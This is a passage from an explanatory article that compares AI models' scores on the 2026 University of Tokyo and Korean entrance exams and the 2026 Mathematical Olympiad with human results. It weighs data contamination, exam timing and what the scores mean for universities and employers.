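Claude ran at its "High" effort setting with a simple request to solve the questions and give the answers. It estimated that it took less than five minutes to answer these and 28 English questions. It solved most of the mathematics without running code, but used Python on two probability and statistics questions to list every possible combination and check its answers.

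The PDF files caused some of the trouble. The formulas reached Claude as garbled text, so it converted the pages to images and read those. Perplexity, an AI search service, skipped a question because it couldn't reliably read a graph of a function. Its one wrong answer was about the area of a triangle inside a hexagonal prism. Perplexity later said it had answered without completing a reliable calculation and couldn't establish whether misreading the diagram had contributed to the error.

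The free version of ChatGPT did much worse than GPT-5.2 Thinking had on the Tokyo paper in the spring. Most of its lost marks came from answers it labelled as unconfirmed, and it got 32 of the other 34 right. Jung doesn't name the model the free version used. Several models with very different abilities share the name "ChatGPT", so a headline about a ChatGPT score is hard to interpret unless it gives the model and its settings.

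Jung warns that this wasn't a controlled ranking, because the products had different settings and tools. The Korean exam marks only final answers, so Claude's 46 out of 46 is more comparable to GPT-5.2's full marks in mathematics on the Common Test than to its 120 on the written paper.

### The International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a better comparison for written proofs. Its six problems are worth 7 points each, and markers read the whole argument. Contestants have nine hours over two days, so the time pressure is lower than in the Tokyo exam, but the problems usually require much more originality.

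In July 2026, Huawei's Celia system and dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese company Xiaohongshu (RedNote), earned full marks at the olympiad. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did the same. Japan Today reports that Huawei, which is also Chinese, and Xiaohongshu received the problems only after the human contestants had finished and had to submit their solutions within a time limit. According to Xiaohongshu, the rules banned human intervention during the test, and the olympiad's organisers graded the solutions. These safeguards are stronger than those described for the Tokyo tests, where the preparatory schools used their own marking criteria.

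Progress at the olympiad was quick, though less abrupt than the jump from 38 to 120. In 2024 a Google system solved four of the six problems, but took two to three days. Chen (2026) notes in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 a year later. So by the summer of 2025 the leading companies had models that could write complete proofs for most olympiad problems. A perfect score on a school-level paper the following spring fits that trend.

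Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, also gave the 2026 olympiad problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, the startup Axiom Math and the Chinese company Moonshot AI. He reported that all four scored 42 out of 42, and wrote that AI had "moved well past IMO math". By late 2026, AI systems were solving research problems that had been open for decades.

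## Is the comparison with human applicants fair?

GPT-5.2's total was 50 points higher than the best human total at the University of Tokyo. It's unclear whether it also beat every applicant in mathematics, because the university doesn't publish marks by subject. The model had advantages that no applicant had, and they matter on a paper that few people could finish in time.

### The human scores

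The highest human total in 2026 was 453.60, in Natural Sciences III. AcademicJobs' *Breaking Down UTokyo's 2026 General Selection Announcement* (2026) puts the lowest successful total in that track at about 346.1 but gives no average. The table compares these totals with the University of Tokyo's own figures for 2024 and 2025.

| Natural Sciences III | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 464.19 | 473.06 | 453.60 |
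| Average | 403.96 | 395.27 | no figure |
| Lowest | 380.48 | 368.67 | about 346.1 |

GPT-5.2's score of 503.59 would have been the highest in any of these years, though the exams differ too much for an exact comparison. In 2024 and 2025, the average successful applicant scored about 25 points above the lowest-scoring one. If that was also true in 2026, the average was around 370, and GPT-5.2 scored more than 130 points above it.

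The 346.1 figure is not very reliable. The page it comes from gives the same highest score as Kyodo News, 453, but contradicts itself about Natural Sciences I. It first lists the fall in that track's minimum score as 17.6 points, then changes this to 9.76. The minimum on the page, 303.39, is 17.6 points below the 2025 minimum, so 17.6 may be the correct fall.

GPT-5.2's lead was much smaller in the humanities, where it scored 452 and the best human total was 434, in Humanities III. The model got all 80 points in mathematics. With 62, it would only have tied the best human total.

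The highest score among thousands of applicants is a demanding benchmark for a model, even if LifePrompt ran the model more than once. AcademicJobs counts 8,329 applicants across the six tracks, of whom 2,990 got in.

Japan Forward describes ChatGPT as effectively the top-ranked successful applicant. That is true of its score out of 550, but GPT-5.2 didn't take the interview required for Natural Sciences III.

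### How much of the lead came from mathematics?

GPT-5.2's 120 in mathematics put its total above the top applicant's. If it had scored 38 instead, its total would have been about 421 points, 32 below the top applicant but still about 75 above the lowest successful total in Natural Sciences III.

It doesn't follow that mathematics produced most of the lead over the top applicant, who may also have done very well in it. The decimals in 453.60 offer a clue, as GPT-5.2's did. If the university gives whole marks on the written papers, the applicant probably had 960 out of 1,000 on the Common Test, since 0.11 × 960 = 105.60. The applicant would then have earned 348 of the 440 points on the written papers. (A score of 860 would also fit, but in 2025 that was below the average for applicants who passed this track's screening.)

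GPT-5.2 earned an estimated 397 points on the written papers, including 277 outside mathematics, so almost all of its lead came from the written papers. It is unclear how much of that lead came from mathematics, because the applicant's mathematics score could be anything from 28 to 120.

| Top applicant's mathematics score | GPT-5.2's lead in mathematics | Its lead in the other written papers | Its lead in the Common Test |
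|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | −11 | 1 |
| 80 | 40 | 9 | 1 |
| 100 | 20 | 29 | 1 |
| 120 | 0 | 49 | 1 |

The only guide to the top applicant's mathematics score is the estimate that 80 or more would be ideal for Natural Sciences III, which is a prediction rather than a record of successful applicants' scores. The top applicant in the whole university may well have scored more than 80. If they scored 100, for instance, they would have been further behind GPT-5.2 in English, Japanese and science than in mathematics.

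The university's published totals don't show whether any applicant scored 120 in mathematics. An applicant who did might not have had the highest total, since they could have done poorly in English. The claim that GPT-5.2 outscored every successful applicant therefore holds for the total, but someone may have matched its perfect score in mathematics.

### Could GPT-5.2 have seen the answers?

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 before the exam, so its original training couldn't have included the paper. But it very probably included similar problems. Number theorists, for example, have known about the two functions in problem 6 since the nineteenth century. The quantity 6 × (f(n) − g(n)) is the number of pairs of integers x and y for which

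x² + xy + y² = n

When n = 1, f(n) is 1 and g(n) is 0, so there should be six pairs. They are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, −1) and the same three with the signs reversed.

A model trained on university textbooks might have already learned how f(n) − g(n) depends on the prime factors of n, which would save it much of the work. Few applicants would know this, because it isn't on the school syllabus. Using such knowledge isn't cheating, since applicants also prepare by studying old problems and learning which methods work, but the model was trained on far more text than any of them could read.

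Published solutions would be a more serious problem, since preparatory schools may have posted theirs before LifePrompt ran its test. With web search, GPT-5.2 might have found Kawaijuku's sample solutions and given the school's instructors something similar. That would also explain why the instructors found its answers so close to model solutions.

There is some evidence that LifePrompt blocked search sites during the University of Tokyo exam. Kyodo News reported in January that the company had done so when it tested ChatGPT on the Common Test. The Asia Business Daily's broadcast is the only source for a similar block on the University of Tokyo exam, and it could have taken this detail from coverage of the January test.

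GPT-5.2's poor history results are also evidence against copying. Preparatory schools publish model answers for world history too, so a model looking up solutions should have scored far more than 25%. It could have searched only for some subjects, but there is no obvious reason it would.

Toshin's same-day test largely avoided the problem because the schools were still writing their solutions, so even a model with web access would have found little. GPT-5.2 scored at least 80% in science on that test, which shows that it could do most of the exam without published answers. But without a separate mark for science mathematics, the test can't rule out that a published solution helped GPT-5.2 earn the last few points of its perfect 120.

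The cleanest test would follow Toshin's timing and report scores in as much detail as LifePrompt did. Testers could run the model on the day of the exam with search turned off and publish its answers before the preparatory schools post theirs.

### Time, fatigue and handwriting

Applicants had 150 minutes for a paper that, by one estimate, should take 225. A student who worked at exactly that pace, made no mistakes and earned points at a steady rate would have 80 of the 120 points when time ran out. The student would miss the other 40 because of the time limit, despite knowing how to solve every problem.

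GPT-5.2 had no comparable difficulty, since Toshin's models needed less than 20 minutes for mathematics. Speed matters when judging how useful a model is. But giving the best applicants as much time as they wanted would tell us more about whether GPT-5.2 understands school mathematics better than they do.

Applicants also have to divide their time between problems, and even a brilliant applicant has little reason to aim for a perfect mathematics score when only the total score across subjects counts. A model can work on each problem separately, so spending a long time on problem 6 needn't leave it less time for problem 2.

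The exam is also tiring. By the time science applicants start mathematics, they have spent 100 minutes on Japanese, and many are nervous. A language model doesn't get tired or nervous, though it can still make careless mistakes.

An applicant gets one attempt and no computer. It's unclear how many times LifePrompt ran GPT-5.2 on the exam or whether the model could use code, so it may have had advantages over applicants.

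Writing by hand also takes time, and a crossed-out or cramped proof can be hard to follow, whereas GPT-5.2's answers were clean text. Drawing is the main exception to this human disadvantage. A student can sketch a region in a minute or two, but a language model may not manage it at all, as Claude's missing figure showed.

Testers could remove some of these differences in future by giving the model one attempt without code, requiring it to draw, and letting strong students finish the paper without a time limit. The differences in speed and breadth of training would remain.

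### What Kurihara and Endo conclude

Satoshi Kurihara, a professor at Keio University who heads the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, thinks humans and AI shouldn't compete on the same terms. He told Kyodo News that AI excels at absorbing huge amounts of existing data, so its high scores are as natural as a calculator's speed at arithmetic. In his view, humans are still better at creating new value, and universities should rethink exams that focus on memorization and calculation.

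Comparing GPT-5.2 Thinking to a calculator works well for speed but less well for the written mathematics paper, where the solver has to choose a method and prove that it works. A calculator does only the operations its user selects. The Todai Robot, which followed a fixed procedure, was closer to a calculator.

GPT-5.2's marks also don't fit the idea that it succeeded mainly by storing knowledge. World history requires far more facts than mathematics, yet it was one of the model's worst subjects, and the markers criticized its logic rather than its knowledge. In mathematics, at least, humans can no longer count on being better at creating something new, given the research problems that AI systems had solved by late 2026.

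Kurihara's case for rethinking exams doesn't depend on the calculator comparison. The exam can still rank applicants fairly if they all sit it without AI, just as a sprint can rank runners who would all lose to a car. It is harder to decide whether universities should select students for skills that a machine now has. Arguably they should, because a student who can't construct a proof will have trouble spotting a mistake in one written by AI. Universities might still want to put less weight on speed, since that is the machine's greatest advantage and the 2026 paper demanded a lot of it.

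Cheating is a more immediate concern. LifePrompt got a perfect set of answers using only images of the questions. An applicant who could secretly photograph the paper and receive text during the exam would have plenty of time to copy out the solutions. Supervision in the exam room therefore matters more than when the best model scored 38.

Endo thinks companies must adopt AI with the long term in mind because it is developing so fast. The results support his point about speed. OpenAI's models went from failing the exam to placing first in two years, and few companies replan their work that quickly.

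The exam is weaker evidence about how well AI would do a particular job. Its questions include all the information needed to solve them, they have known solutions, and someone checks the answers. An employee may have to work out what the problem is, find missing information, and notice when a customer wants something different from what they asked for. GPT-5.2's scores also varied by subject, from 25% to 100%. According to The Asia Business Daily, *Nikkei* concluded from such differences that models have different strengths depending on their training data and design. A company that chose a model for its mathematics score could be disappointed by the reports it writes.

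None of the main news reports on LifePrompt's test quotes the University of Tokyo or a school mathematics teacher. Some schools already use AI in their teaching, including a system from Nagase that helps teachers correct essays and English compositions. Nagase also says that its Toshin students, many of whom practise with its AI-based courses, averaged 102.5 points more than other students on the 2026 Common Test, which is marked out of 1,000. That gap may mostly reflect who enrols at Toshin, but some of the human applicants did have AI's help in preparing for the exam.
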